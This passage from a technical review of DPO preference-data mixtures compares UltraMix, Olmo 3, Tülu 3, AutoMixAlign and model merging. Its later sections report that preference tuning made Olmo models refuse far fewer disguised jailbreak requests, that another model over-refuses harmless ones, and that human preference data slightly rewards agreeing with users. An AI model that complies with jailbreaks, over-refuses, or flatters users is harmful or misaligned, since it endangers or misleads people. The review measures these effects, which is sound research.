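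|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 59.56 | 53.96 | 53.74 |
| TuluDPO after the order check | 60.48 | 54.94 | 54.45 |
| UltraMix, 170k | 60.48 | 54.16 | 53.60 |
| UltraMix, 187k | 61.62 | 55.36 | 54.70 |
| UltraMix, 190k | 62.05 | 56.04 | 55.48 |

On Llama, the 170,000-pair version leads TuluDPO by 0.2 points but trails by 0.14 when TruthfulQA is left out, and both differences are small enough to be noise. The 190,000-pair version leads by 1.7 points without TruthfulQA and by at least 1.9 when any other single benchmark is left out. It beats TuluDPO on 13 of the 14 benchmarks and trails by 0.03 points on the other. On Qwen, the lead is 2.5 points with TruthfulQA and 2.4 without it.

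TruthfulQA needed this check because the original UltraFeedback includes some of its questions, and the paper reports no decontamination of the combined data. Llama's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.8 with TuluDPO to 63.3 with the final mixture, but contamination doesn't seem to explain most of this gain. Training on TuluDPO after the order check already gave 61.3, and that filtered set is a subset of TuluDPO, whose makers had removed overlapping questions. Training on the full UltraFeedback gave only 50.3.

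The same row of the table shows that the simplest step, the order check, alone gave TuluDPO almost half of UltraMix's advantage on Llama and more than a third on Qwen. On Llama, the order-checked TuluDPO also beat the 170,000-pair version, so the extra filters and the four additional datasets had at first made results worse. Filtered TuluDPO supplies 81% of the pairs in the final mixture.

Djuhera and colleagues also removed parts of the recipe to find out which ones mattered.

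| Filtering of the five datasets | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Order check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Quality and subject, without the order check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Full recipe | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| *TuluDPO, unfiltered, for comparison* | *53.96* | *59.56* |

They conclude that the filters work only in combination. Removing the order check loses more than three points, which supports this, but the first row, where the order check is the only filter, is hard to explain. There, the combined data gave Llama a MATH score of 13.8, while each of the five datasets, filtered in the same way and used alone, gave between 15.3 and 22.8. A mixture can do worse than its best component, but doing worse than all of them is odd. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the datasets interfered with one another or that run happened to go badly.

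The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The researchers also used one set of DPO settings per model instead of tuning them for each dataset. For Llama and Qwen, they took these settings from the Tülu 3 recipe, which its makers had tuned on their own data. If anything, this favours TuluDPO and mixtures derived from it over the other four datasets, but it is unlikely to explain UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO itself.

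A more serious concern is that the researchers adjusted the mixture using the same 14 tests they then used to evaluate it. The first version was weak in code, maths and instruction following, so they added pairs to correct this. Results from six more models show that the gain isn't specific to Llama or Qwen, but those models were tested on the same questions. None of the 14 tests measures safety or uses open-ended conversation. Testing on a suite that wasn't used to adjust the mixture would show how much of the two-point gain extends beyond these tests.

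### How much to filter

*LIONs* seems to give reason for caution about filtering. Yu and colleagues used five methods to select 10,000 pairs from their 264,000, based on criteria such as length, response quality and variety of prompts. A random sample of 100,000 pairs beat every selection. Only one method was competitive with a random sample of 10,000 on both benchmarks. It first dropped pairs with a score gap below two, then took the pairs with the best chosen responses for each gap size.

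UltraMix is consistent with this result because it filters much less severely. The methods in *LIONs* discarded 96% of the pairs, while UltraMix kept more than 40% of its source data and is 70% the size of TuluDPO. Removing pairs that are probably mislabelled is a different task from finding the best few. Severe filtering can also reduce variety, which scoring each pair separately doesn't measure.

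*LIONs* uses random samples as a control, but Djuhera and colleagues didn't train a model on 190,000 random pairs from TuluDPO to compare with UltraMix. That comparison would have shown directly how much their selection contributed. Any developer who filters a dataset can make the same comparison with one more training run. If the filtered set doesn't clearly beat a random set of the same size, the filter has reduced the amount of data without clearly improving on random selection.

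Filtering can easily take more compute than it saves in a single training run. UltraMix cut the DPO training time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 11 hours to 8, but that figure excludes running a 70-billion-parameter model over about 440,000 prompts and a reward model over twice as many responses. All the annotations are public, though, so others can apply the order check to these five datasets by comparing two stored numbers.

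## Setting the share of each subject and the size of the dataset

After choosing a source of preference pairs, a developer must decide how many to take from each subject and how many to use in total. In the most detailed public trials, those for Olmo 3, adding code or maths prompts did not reliably improve performance in the same subject.

### Olmo 3's trials by subject

Ettinger and colleagues set the shares for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, in five steps:

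1. They drew 100,000 prompts almost at random from their pool as a base mixture. The one restriction was a limit of 35% on WildChat.
2. They removed one subject at a time and trained again.
3. They trained on 50,000 pairs from the base plus 50,000 from a single subject.
4. Guided by the results, they made nine candidate mixtures by hand and compared them with the random base.
5. They kept the candidate that scored best.

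The table shows the results of the first three steps. The mean in the last column excludes HumanEval+ because its scores varied far more than those of the other tests.

| Training data | Mean of nine tests | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean without HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 56.2 | 29.8 | 47.6 |
| Base mixture | 54.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 | 52.5 |
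| Without code | 53.6 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 67.9 | 40.6 | 52.1 |
| Without maths | 54.4 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 | 52.8 |
| Without science | 52.8 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 67.0 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| Without chat | 53.1 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 67.6 | 39.3 | 52.3 |
| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 66.3 | 34.8 | 50.5 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 51.0 | 18.1 | 67.3 | 35.4 | 51.0 |
| Without miscellaneous prompts | 48.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 65.3 | 31.2 | 49.5 |
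| Half extra code | 51.1 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 36.3 | 51.0 |
| Half extra maths | 53.3 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 | 51.6 |
| Half extra chat | 53.0 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 65.7 | 44.7 | 51.1 |

DPO did not need maths prompts to improve maths performance. It raised the MATH score by 11.1 points with the base mixture and by 11.0 with no maths prompts. Removing maths also left the overall mean unchanged to within noise, although Ettinger and colleagues conclude that every subject is useful.

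The miscellaneous group mattered most. It includes prompts that the model had not seen during SFT, and removing it lowered the mean score by six points and the HumanEval+ score by 30. Such a group would be easy to overlook when planning a mixture around named skills.

The description of these trials doesn't specify whether pairs from other subjects replaced those from the missing subject. If they didn't, those runs also used fewer pairs, and part of each loss could come from the smaller dataset.

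### The final shares

The next table gives the compositions that Ettinger and colleagues chose for Olmo 3 Instruct (259,922 prompts) and the larger reasoning model (200,000 prompts).

| Subject | Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| General chat | 11.8% | 21.2% |
| Coding | 16.0% | 11.7% |
| Science | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| Maths | 10.4% | 9.7% |
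| Safety | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Prompts not used in SFT (mostly UltraFeedback) | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| Other (tables and older language tasks) | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Conversations with several turns | 3.8% | – |
| Multilingual | 2.5% | 2.0% |

No subject dominates either mixture. Maths has a modest share even in the reasoning model, whose benchmarks include several maths competitions.

For the reasoning model, the developers started with the three best mixtures from the Instruct experiments, generated reasoning responses to those prompts, and kept the mixture that performed best. Testing only three mixtures saved a great deal of compute, because long chains of reasoning take a lot of it to generate and train on, but it could miss a mixture that works well only with long reasoning.

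Ettinger and colleagues report that their hand-made mixtures beat random sampling. The best of nine candidates is likely to score somewhat higher than a single baseline by chance alone, so a small lead would mean little. The percentages are a sensible starting point for someone with similar data, but there is no evidence that 16% code is better than 12% or 20%.

### Why more code lowered a code score

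When half of the data was extra code, the HumanEval+ score fell from 68.5 to 51.7. Run-to-run scoring noise cannot explain a drop of about 17 points on this test.

Ettinger and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt's subject doesn't determine how its two responses differ. If both responses to a coding prompt contain a correct function but the chosen one has a longer explanation, DPO teaches the model to explain more, and the pair doesn't improve its coding. A science prompt could improve coding more if only its chosen response reasons carefully. The maths results fit this explanation, since the whole gain came from pairs on other subjects.

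Tülu 3's developers similarly made preference pairs from three sets of synthetic "persona" prompts, for instruction following, maths and code, and found that only the instruction-following pairs improved their target benchmark. The maths and code pairs slightly lowered the average score.

However, the extra code may not have damaged Olmo 3's coding ability. Its score on LiveCodeBench, the other coding test, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Across the 11 mixtures in the table, HumanEval+ scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with LiveCodeBench scores but 0.98 with scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat. Whatever lowered the HumanEval+ score probably affected chat responses too. The cause could be a change in response format or length, for example if the scoring program could no longer find the code in some responses.

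The extra code also displaced half of the base mixture, including half of the miscellaneous and safety prompts that seemed to support HumanEval+. That loss may have contributed, but it is not enough on its own, because HumanEval+ stayed within two points of its base score when extra maths or extra chat displaced just as much.

An experiment could test the official explanation by keeping the code prompts the same and changing only the contrast between the responses:

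1. Generate many responses to each coding prompt and run them against unit tests.
2. Build one set of pairs in which the chosen response passes and the rejected one fails, with similar length and formatting.
3. Build a second set from the same prompts in which both responses pass, but an LLM judge prefers the explanation in one of them.
4. Add equal numbers of each set to the same base mixture, and train with several seeds.

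If the contrast matters more than the subject, only the first set should raise both coding scores. The developer should also read the failed HumanEval+ answers, or rescore them with a more lenient program, to see whether the model wrote worse code or only presented it differently.

### Does more data help?

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 give different answers about size.

| Experiment | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
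| Tülu 3, unique prompts | Pairs, each with a new prompt | Several benchmarks improved noticeably as the dataset grew |
| Tülu 3, repeated prompts | From 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and 383,000, all on the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts | Average about the same, with slight losses on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval |
| Olmo 3 | Pairs written by one large and one small model | AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell; AIME 2024 was still rising when they began to fall |

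The Olmo 3 curves show that dataset size also affects the balance between skills. Even if every subject keeps the same share, stopping at 100,000 pairs favours chat and logic puzzles, while training on more pairs favours competition maths.

The two projects may disagree partly because more pairs also mean more training. In the final recipes, each model was trained on its data once, so doubling the pairs doubled the number of updates. Olmo 3's decline could have come from too many updates rather than too many prompts. Ettinger and colleagues favour this explanation. They treat dataset size as a way to control the total amount of optimisation, and they tuned it together with the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model.

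Their final settings are consistent with that. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model used 260,000 pairs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while the reasoning model of the same size used 150,000 at $8 \times 10^{-8}$. The product of pairs and learning rate is about 22 times larger for the Instruct model. Both datasets are well above the 75,000 to 100,000 pairs at which two of the curves peaked, so that range is not a general limit.

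In the repeated-prompt experiment, the model received about six times as many updates with 383,000 pairs as with 64,000, but the average score did not improve. Tülu 3's gains with unique prompts therefore probably came from the variety of the prompts rather than from longer training.

The preference pairs also differed. Tülu 3 used responses from many models and had an AI judge rate them, while the Olmo 3 curves used responses from one fixed pair of models. Once the model being trained has learned the useful difference between those two models, further training may mostly teach it their habits. That would make Olmo 3's curves turn down earlier, but neither project tested this.

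To separate these causes, a developer could train one model for four passes over 50,000 pairs and another for one pass over 200,000 different pairs, with the same learning rate schedule. Both models then receive the same number of updates. If the model trained on the larger set is clearly better, new prompts are worth collecting. If both models do worse than one trained for a single pass over 100,000 pairs, the model needs fewer updates or a lower learning rate.

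### Equal shares and weights learned during training

Hand-made mixtures need someone to interpret the trials and many training runs, so researchers have looked for ways to set the weights automatically. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, did this for DPO. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a separate specialist model on each subject and record its loss on every pair.
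2. Train one general model on all subjects, and give more weight to whichever subject is furthest behind its specialist.

If $L(\theta, z)$ is the general model's DPO loss on pair $z$ and $L(\theta_i, z)$ is the loss of the specialist for subject $i$, the second stage minimises

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{L(\theta,z) - L(\theta_i,z),\, 0\}$$

where $D_i$ is the set of pairs for that subject. Suppose the general model has a loss of 0.55 on code and 0.65 on chat, and the specialists reach 0.40 and 0.60 on every pair. Chat has the higher loss, but code has the larger excess, 0.15 against 0.05, so code gets more weight. Comparing with a specialist prevents a subject from getting extra weight merely because its pairs are hard to tell apart.

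Corrado and colleagues tried two versions, one that changes how much each subject counts in the loss and one that changes how often training draws from it. They compared both with simpler methods on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, using Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback for helpfulness, CodeUltraFeedback for code and SafeRLHF for safety. Each score below is a mean over three to five benchmarks.

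| Method | Helpfulness and code | Helpfulness and safety | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Pool all pairs | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Draw equally from each subject | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Average the specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing the loss | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing the sampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

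AutoMixAlign came first in all three comparisons. Neither of the simple rules, equal sampling and pooling, was reliable, since equal sampling beat pooling by four points in the second column but lost to it by six in the third.

The learned shares may not be the main reason for the improvement. In the first comparison, the weights moved towards the Chatbot Arena data early but ended close to equal. Yet the model trained on equal shares throughout scored 35.47, while the adaptive version scored 40.19. AutoMixAlign also stops training on a pair once the general model matches the specialist, which could prevent the kind of overtraining that may have lowered Olmo 3's scores. A run with fixed equal shares and the same stopping rule would separate the two effects.

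The experiments also leave out the most relevant comparison, a mixture that a developer has tuned by hand over several runs, and they cover at most three broad subjects. How a developer divides the data into subjects affects the result, as Corrado and colleagues show with an extreme case. They split a mixture of code and safety into 11 tasks, only one of which was safety. The version that changes the loss still drew equally from all 11, so it trained on too few safety pairs and reached at most 90% on a toxicity test, while the other version came close to 100%.

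The method needs only about as many updates as two ordinary DPO runs, however many subjects there are. Removing and adding every subject in turn would take far more, so the method is a reasonable candidate for a comparison.

### Weights from small trial runs

Another approach is to find good shares through trial runs that use little compute, often on a smaller model, and then use those shares in the full run. Most of this work concerns pretraining. According to *FastMix* (2026), DoReMi adjusts the shares while training a small model, and RegMix trains hundreds of small models on different mixtures and fits a regression to predict the best one. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) used small runs to fit a formula for the loss, then used the resulting shares to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens.

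These methods usually predict loss, which is a poor target for preference tuning. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that validation loss doesn't always agree with benchmark accuracy, even in pretraining. In DPO, a subject can have a low loss just because its chosen responses are longer. A regression for preference data should therefore predict benchmark scores, even though they are noisier and need more trial runs. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes methods that can do this because they treat performance as an unknown function of the mixture and learn it from the results.

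*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models for sovereign AI, describes a rare test on preference data. Its developers searched for a DPO mixture with low-compute proxy runs, then continued the search on the full-scale model. The best mixture from the proxy runs was not the best at full scale, and without further search it would have done worse than the mixture chosen by hand. The final mixture raised the target score from 0.20 to 0.70 and also had the highest ordinary average, including on tasks that the search had not used.

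The rise to 0.70 may exaggerate the improvement, because the target was a geometric mean, which one very low score can drag down. Three tasks at 0.7 and one at 0.005 have a geometric mean of 0.20 but an ordinary mean of 0.53. The failed transfer is more useful to a developer, who can use small runs to eliminate poor mixtures but has to compare the leading ones on the real model.

The mixtures in Tülu 3 are another reason for caution. Tülu 3 included the persona instruction-following pairs in the mixture for its 8-billion-parameter model but left them out for the 70-billion one, which got 83,000 extra WildChat prompts instead. In the published trials, the smaller model's mixture averaged 61.99, while the same mixture without the persona pairs averaged 62.27. Tülu 3 accepted the lower average to get a better IFEval score.

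### Merging models tuned on separate subjects

A developer can also leave the data unmixed, tune one model per subject, and combine the models afterwards. If $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the SFT model and $\theta_i$ those of the model tuned on subject $i$, the simplest merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Changing the weights $w_i$ requires no new training, so the developer can try dozens of combinations and only has to evaluate each one. Adding a subject takes one more training run.

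Merging usually beats simple data mixing in the available comparisons. In Corrado and colleagues' experiments, averaging the specialists beat pooling the data all three times, by 0.6 to 4.3 points. It beat equal sampling twice but lost to it by 2.7 points on helpfulness and safety, and it lost to AutoMixAlign all three times. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They report that their own merging method beat data mixing by 2 to 5% and earlier merging methods by 1 to 3%. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

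Models tuned with DPO may merge better than models tuned with SFT. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) merged models tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness. Merging lowered the helpfulness score from 0.668 to 0.641 for the DPO models and from 0.631 to 0.521 for the SFT models. The model was GPT-2 Medium, which is small and old, so modern models may behave differently.

Large weights on ordinary DPO updates can make a merged model unstable. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model separately for helpfulness and verbosity, using 6,000 pairs for each. Raising the weight on the verbosity update to up to five times its normal size made some merged models much less helpful. A variant of DPO that trains a linear approximation of the model gave smoother trade-offs and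 beat DPO on the pooled 12,000 pairs. These results are preliminary because a reward model scored the responses to only 100 prompts.

The order of merging and DPO also matters. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as Yang and colleagues', compared merging SFT models before DPO with merging them after it. Merging before DPO reduced harmful responses more (6.5% against 3.1%) but improved general performance less (3% against 7%).

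For large models, the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models for a company's internal requests. Training on three kinds of reward together needed 1.7 times the budget to match a merge of separately trained models. Whether the same holds for DPO at that size is unknown.

### A plan for six subjects

Suppose a developer has preference pairs on chat, instruction following, maths, code, science and safety, and has enough compute for a few dozen training runs. The plan below starts with an equal share of each subject and uses 100,000 pairs per run unless otherwise noted.

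| Training data | Runs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, three random seeds | 3 | How much do scores vary between training runs? |
| One subject removed, the others scaled up to fill the gap | 6 | What does the model lose without this subject? |
| Half equal shares, half one subject | 6 | What does more of this subject add? |
| Two subjects removed together, for three chosen pairs of subjects | 3 | Can one subject replace another? |
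| Mixtures made by hand or with AutoMixAlign | 4 | Which shares work best together? |
| The best two mixtures at another learning rate | 2 | Does the winner depend on the learning rate? |
| The best mixture with 50,000 and 200,000 pairs | 2 | Is the dataset too small or too large? |
| The best mixture with two new seeds | 2 | How good is it really? |

The plan requires 28 runs on a total of about 2.85 million pairs. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours to train on 271,000 pairs with eight H100 processors. At that rate, the runs would take about 105 hours on the same machine, plus time for evaluation and, if AutoMixAlign is one of the candidates, for training its specialist models.

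Replacing the removed pairs with pairs from the other subjects keeps the dataset the same size, but changing one subject's share always changes others. Removing a subject raises each of the others from 17% to 20%. Adding 50,000 code pairs raises code to 58% and halves the share of every other subject. A drop in performance can come from the subject whose share grew or from those whose shares shrank, and comparing the six half-and-half runs helps to tell which.

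One-at-a-time trials also miss interactions between subjects. If $s$ is the mean score, the interaction between subjects A and B is

$$I = s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{without A}} - s_{\text{without B}} + s_{\text{without both}}$$

Suppose the full mixture scores 54, removing either maths or science alone gives 53, and removing both gives 49. Then $I = 54 - 53 - 53 + 49 = -3$. Removing one subject lowers the score by only 1 point because the other provides much of the same benefit, so a developer who relied on the single removals might drop both and lose 5 points.

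Subjects can also interfere with each other. In Corrado and colleagues' first experiment, the chat specialist scored 44.6 on MBPP, a coding test, and the code specialist scored 52.2. The model trained on both datasets combined scored 37.8, lower than either, a drop that testing each dataset separately would not have revealed.

Six subjects form 15 pairs, so the plan tests only those most suspected of interacting, such as maths with science, code with instruction following, and chat with safety. Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects because the formula combines four scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between training runs, $I$ has a standard deviation of 1.0, and an interaction must be about two points to stand out from the noise. A regression with every pairwise interaction has 21 coefficients, so fitting it would require more than 21 different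 mixtures.

The runs at another learning rate are easy to skip, but they can change which mixture scores higher. The Tülu 3 paper compares two mixtures on its 70-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the first scored 72.7 and the second 71.1. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the first scored 71.2 and the second 74.4. A comparison at only the higher rate would have favored the first mixture, even though the second achieved the best score overall.

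## Checking for side effects that an average hides

Preference tuning can raise a model's average score while making the model worse at something that matters. DPO did this to Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the larger version of Olmo 3 Instruct. The plain mean of its 20 published scores rose from 52.1 to 61.4, and only two scores fell, IFEval by 0.4 points and the safety average by 3.2. But one component of the safety average fell much further. The SFT model refused 83.5% of harmful requests that attackers might disguise to get past its safeguards, while the DPO model refused only 51.5%.

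Repeated averaging shrinks such a loss almost to nothing. The refusal rate makes up half of one safety test, that test is one of six in the safety average, and the safety average is one of the 20 scores. A 32-point drop therefore lowers the overall mean by $32/(2 \times 6 \times 20) \approx 0.13$ points. The gain on AlpacaEval alone, from 42.2 to 69.7, raises it by 1.4. Part of that gain may reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, because GPT-4.1 picked the winners in some of the training pairs and also judged this version of AlpacaEval.

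Other side effects leave the average untouched because nothing in the suite measures them. Response length and sycophancy often go unnoticed for this reason.

### Longer responses

AI judges tend to rate more informative responses as more helpful, so they often choose longer ones. Labelling pairs by model size has a similar effect, because larger models write more. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that compared a large model with a small one.

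The ordinary DPO loss makes this bias easy to learn. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long response has more terms that can raise its log-ratio. Suppose the chosen response has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The log-ratios become 6 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (6 - 1) = 0.5$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

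Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens, as Lambert and colleagues did, removes this shortcut, because both log-ratios become 0.01 and the margin is zero. But a model can still learn the pattern in the data. Olmo 3's developers used the length-normalised loss and still found that unfiltered preference data made responses much longer.

They therefore limited the length difference between the two responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, but not in other subjects, since longer responses had helped with reasoning tasks. However, a fixed limit ignores relative length. It keeps a pair in which the preferred response has 150 tokens and the other has 50, but drops a pair with 1,200 and 1,050 tokens. A developer whose users mostly ask short questions could limit the length ratio as well.

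After DPO, the length-controlled model gave shorter responses but scored lower on benchmarks that reward long working, especially AIME and MATH. The developers almost always preferred its answers in informal tests, and they decided to prioritize usability. After reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model scored higher than the other model, and its training was steadier. The developers suspect that this is because responses in that stage of the 7-billion-parameter model's training were limited to about 8,000 tokens, which leaves a concise model more room to reason. A model with a larger limit might not benefit as much.

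A length-controlled AlpacaEval score adjusts the judge's verdict for length, but users still have to read the longer answers. Developers should therefore also record the average number of tokens per response, by subject, on the same prompts before and after tuning. If they filter the preference data by length, they should also train on a random sample of the same size to see how much the filter hurts performance. The filter may also remove many prompts that need long answers, so they should check the mix of prompts that remains.

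### What a safety average mixes together

A safe model has to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. Olmo 3's safety average combines six tests of these two abilities. The table gives the scores before and after DPO. WildJailbreak has two rows because its score is the mean of two parts.

| Test | What earns a high score | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
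| WildJailbreak, harmful part | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | 80.9 → 72.5 | 83.5 → 51.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless part | Answering harmless requests that look like attacks | 88.1 → 96.4 | 86.9 → 99.6 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Refusing harmful requests inside a well-known jailbreak template | 90.0 → 82.9 | 93.6 → 84.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | Refusing under 13 methods of attack | 84.8 → 85.2 | 91.3 → 86.0 |
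| HarmBench | Responding safely to 320 harmful requests | 87.7 → 94.3 | 90.5 → 93.9 |
| WildGuard-Test | Responding safely to 749 adversarial prompts | 98.8 → 99.8 | 98.9 → 98.3 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones that resemble them | 91.3 → 93.1 | 93.0 → 95.1 |
| Safety average | – | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model refused fewer disguised harmful requests and answered more harmless ones, but its average barely moved because the two changes cancelled out almost exactly. The 32-billion-parameter model changed in the same direction, and its losses outweighed its gains. Both models also did worse on StrongReject, a set of jailbreak prompts that the developers had kept out of the development suite. The smaller model's score fell from 93.5 to 89.2, and the larger model's fell from 95.5 to 89.3. HarmBench scores rose for both models, so the damage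 was mainly to their resistance to jailbreaks.

Two models with similar safety averages can have opposite problems. K2-V2 70B Instruct, another open model, averages 88.5, close to the 88.9 of the larger Olmo model after DPO. K2-V2 refuses 99.6% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak but answers only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

A standard calculation from signal detection theory helps to tell whether a model has become more willing to answer in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose each request has a level of apparent danger, and the model refuses when that level passes a threshold. If the levels for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

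$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) + \Phi^{-1}(a)$$

where $h$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, $a$ is the share of harmless ones it answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the threshold raises one share and lowers the other but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

On WildJailbreak, $d'$ is 1.1 for K2-V2. DPO raised it from 2.1 to 2.7 for the larger Olmo model and from 2.1 to 2.4 for the smaller one. The Olmo models' threshold moved towards answering, but judging by $d'$, they did not get worse at recognising harmful requests. The value of 2.7 is imprecise because the test has only 250 harmless prompts and the model refused about one of them. With three more refusals, it would be 2.2. The fall in $h$ is much more certain because it comes from 2,000 prompts.

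### How safety pairs move the threshold

Training on safety pairs in which a refusal is preferred to an answer makes the model more likely to refuse, and some of that effect will spread to harmless requests with similar wording. Pairs in which an answer is preferred to a refusal have the opposite effect. Developers therefore can't tell much about how a mixture will affect refusals from its share of safety pairs unless they also know how many pairs of each kind it contains.

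About 10% of the prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data are safety prompts, and nearly half of these come from the WildJailbreak training set. In many of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected one, both with reasoning switched off. In that mode, Qwen 3 32B refuses only 25.7% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test. Whenever it complied with a harmful request and the smaller model refused, choosing the larger model's response would have marked the harmful answer as the better one.

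This could explain much of the drop, but the developers did not test it, and it does not explain why the HarmBench scores rose or why the smaller Olmo model lost so much less. In their trials by subject, they trained one model without safety pairs, but none of the nine benchmarks they used measured safety. The clearest evidence on the share of safety data comes from Corrado and colleagues, whose model did worse on a toxicity test when safety was only one of 11 equally sampled tasks.

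A developer can check the pairs directly:

1. Label every safety prompt as harmful or harmless, and every response as a refusal or an answer.
2. For harmful prompts, remove pairs in which an answer beats a refusal.
3. For harmless prompts, remove pairs in which a refusal beats an answer.
4. Train with several shares of the remaining safety pairs, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and plot $h$ against $a$.

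If $h$ falls but $d'$ stays steady, adding pairs that favour refusal should move the threshold back. If $d'$ falls, the mixture needs additional harmful and harmless prompts that resemble each other. As with LLM judges, the program that labels refusals in the training data should differ from the one that scores the test.

Reporting accuracy alone can also hide a change in bias. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups, and some of the questions don't include enough information to answer them. Bias towards stereotypes on those questions rose after DPO in all four Olmo 3 models with published results, two Instruct and two Think. The largest rise, from 8.6 to 11.0, was in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, even though its overall accuracy on BBQ went up slightly. These changes are small, but four in the same direction justify reporting the bias score separately.

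### Agreement with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user against the evidence. A common explanation is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and preference tuning passes this preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three human-labelled datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, which collects choices among four responses from annotators in five countries.

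They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether each claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On 299 other responses, the grading method matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

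| Dataset | Gap | Chosen agrees more | Chosen agrees less | No difference | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The preference for agreement is modest. Picking the response that agrees more, and guessing at random when the two agree equally, would match the chosen response 55% of the time in HH-RLHF, 54% in Chatbot Arena and 51% in Community Alignment. Among only the pairs that differ in agreement, the response that agrees more wins about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is enough for a model to learn the preference from thousands of pairs.

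Agreement is only a fault when the claim doesn't deserve it, so the gap for each kind of claim matters more than the total.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or about other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or about other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

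Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where invalid moral claims have the largest gap of the eight kinds of claim in their main comparison. Some of these figures may be imprecise, because a kind of claim needed only a little over 100 pairs to be included. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 14 percentage points either way.

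The Community Alignment dataset looks best, possibly because of its instructions and wider range of annotators. Three of the researchers also helped create it, so an independent check would be useful.

None of this shows that the three datasets make a tuned model sycophantic, because the researchers did not train any models on the labels. A small preference in the data could grow, shrink or disappear during training. A dataset full of valid user claims could also teach a model to agree in general, even if its annotators rewarded agreement only when the user was right.

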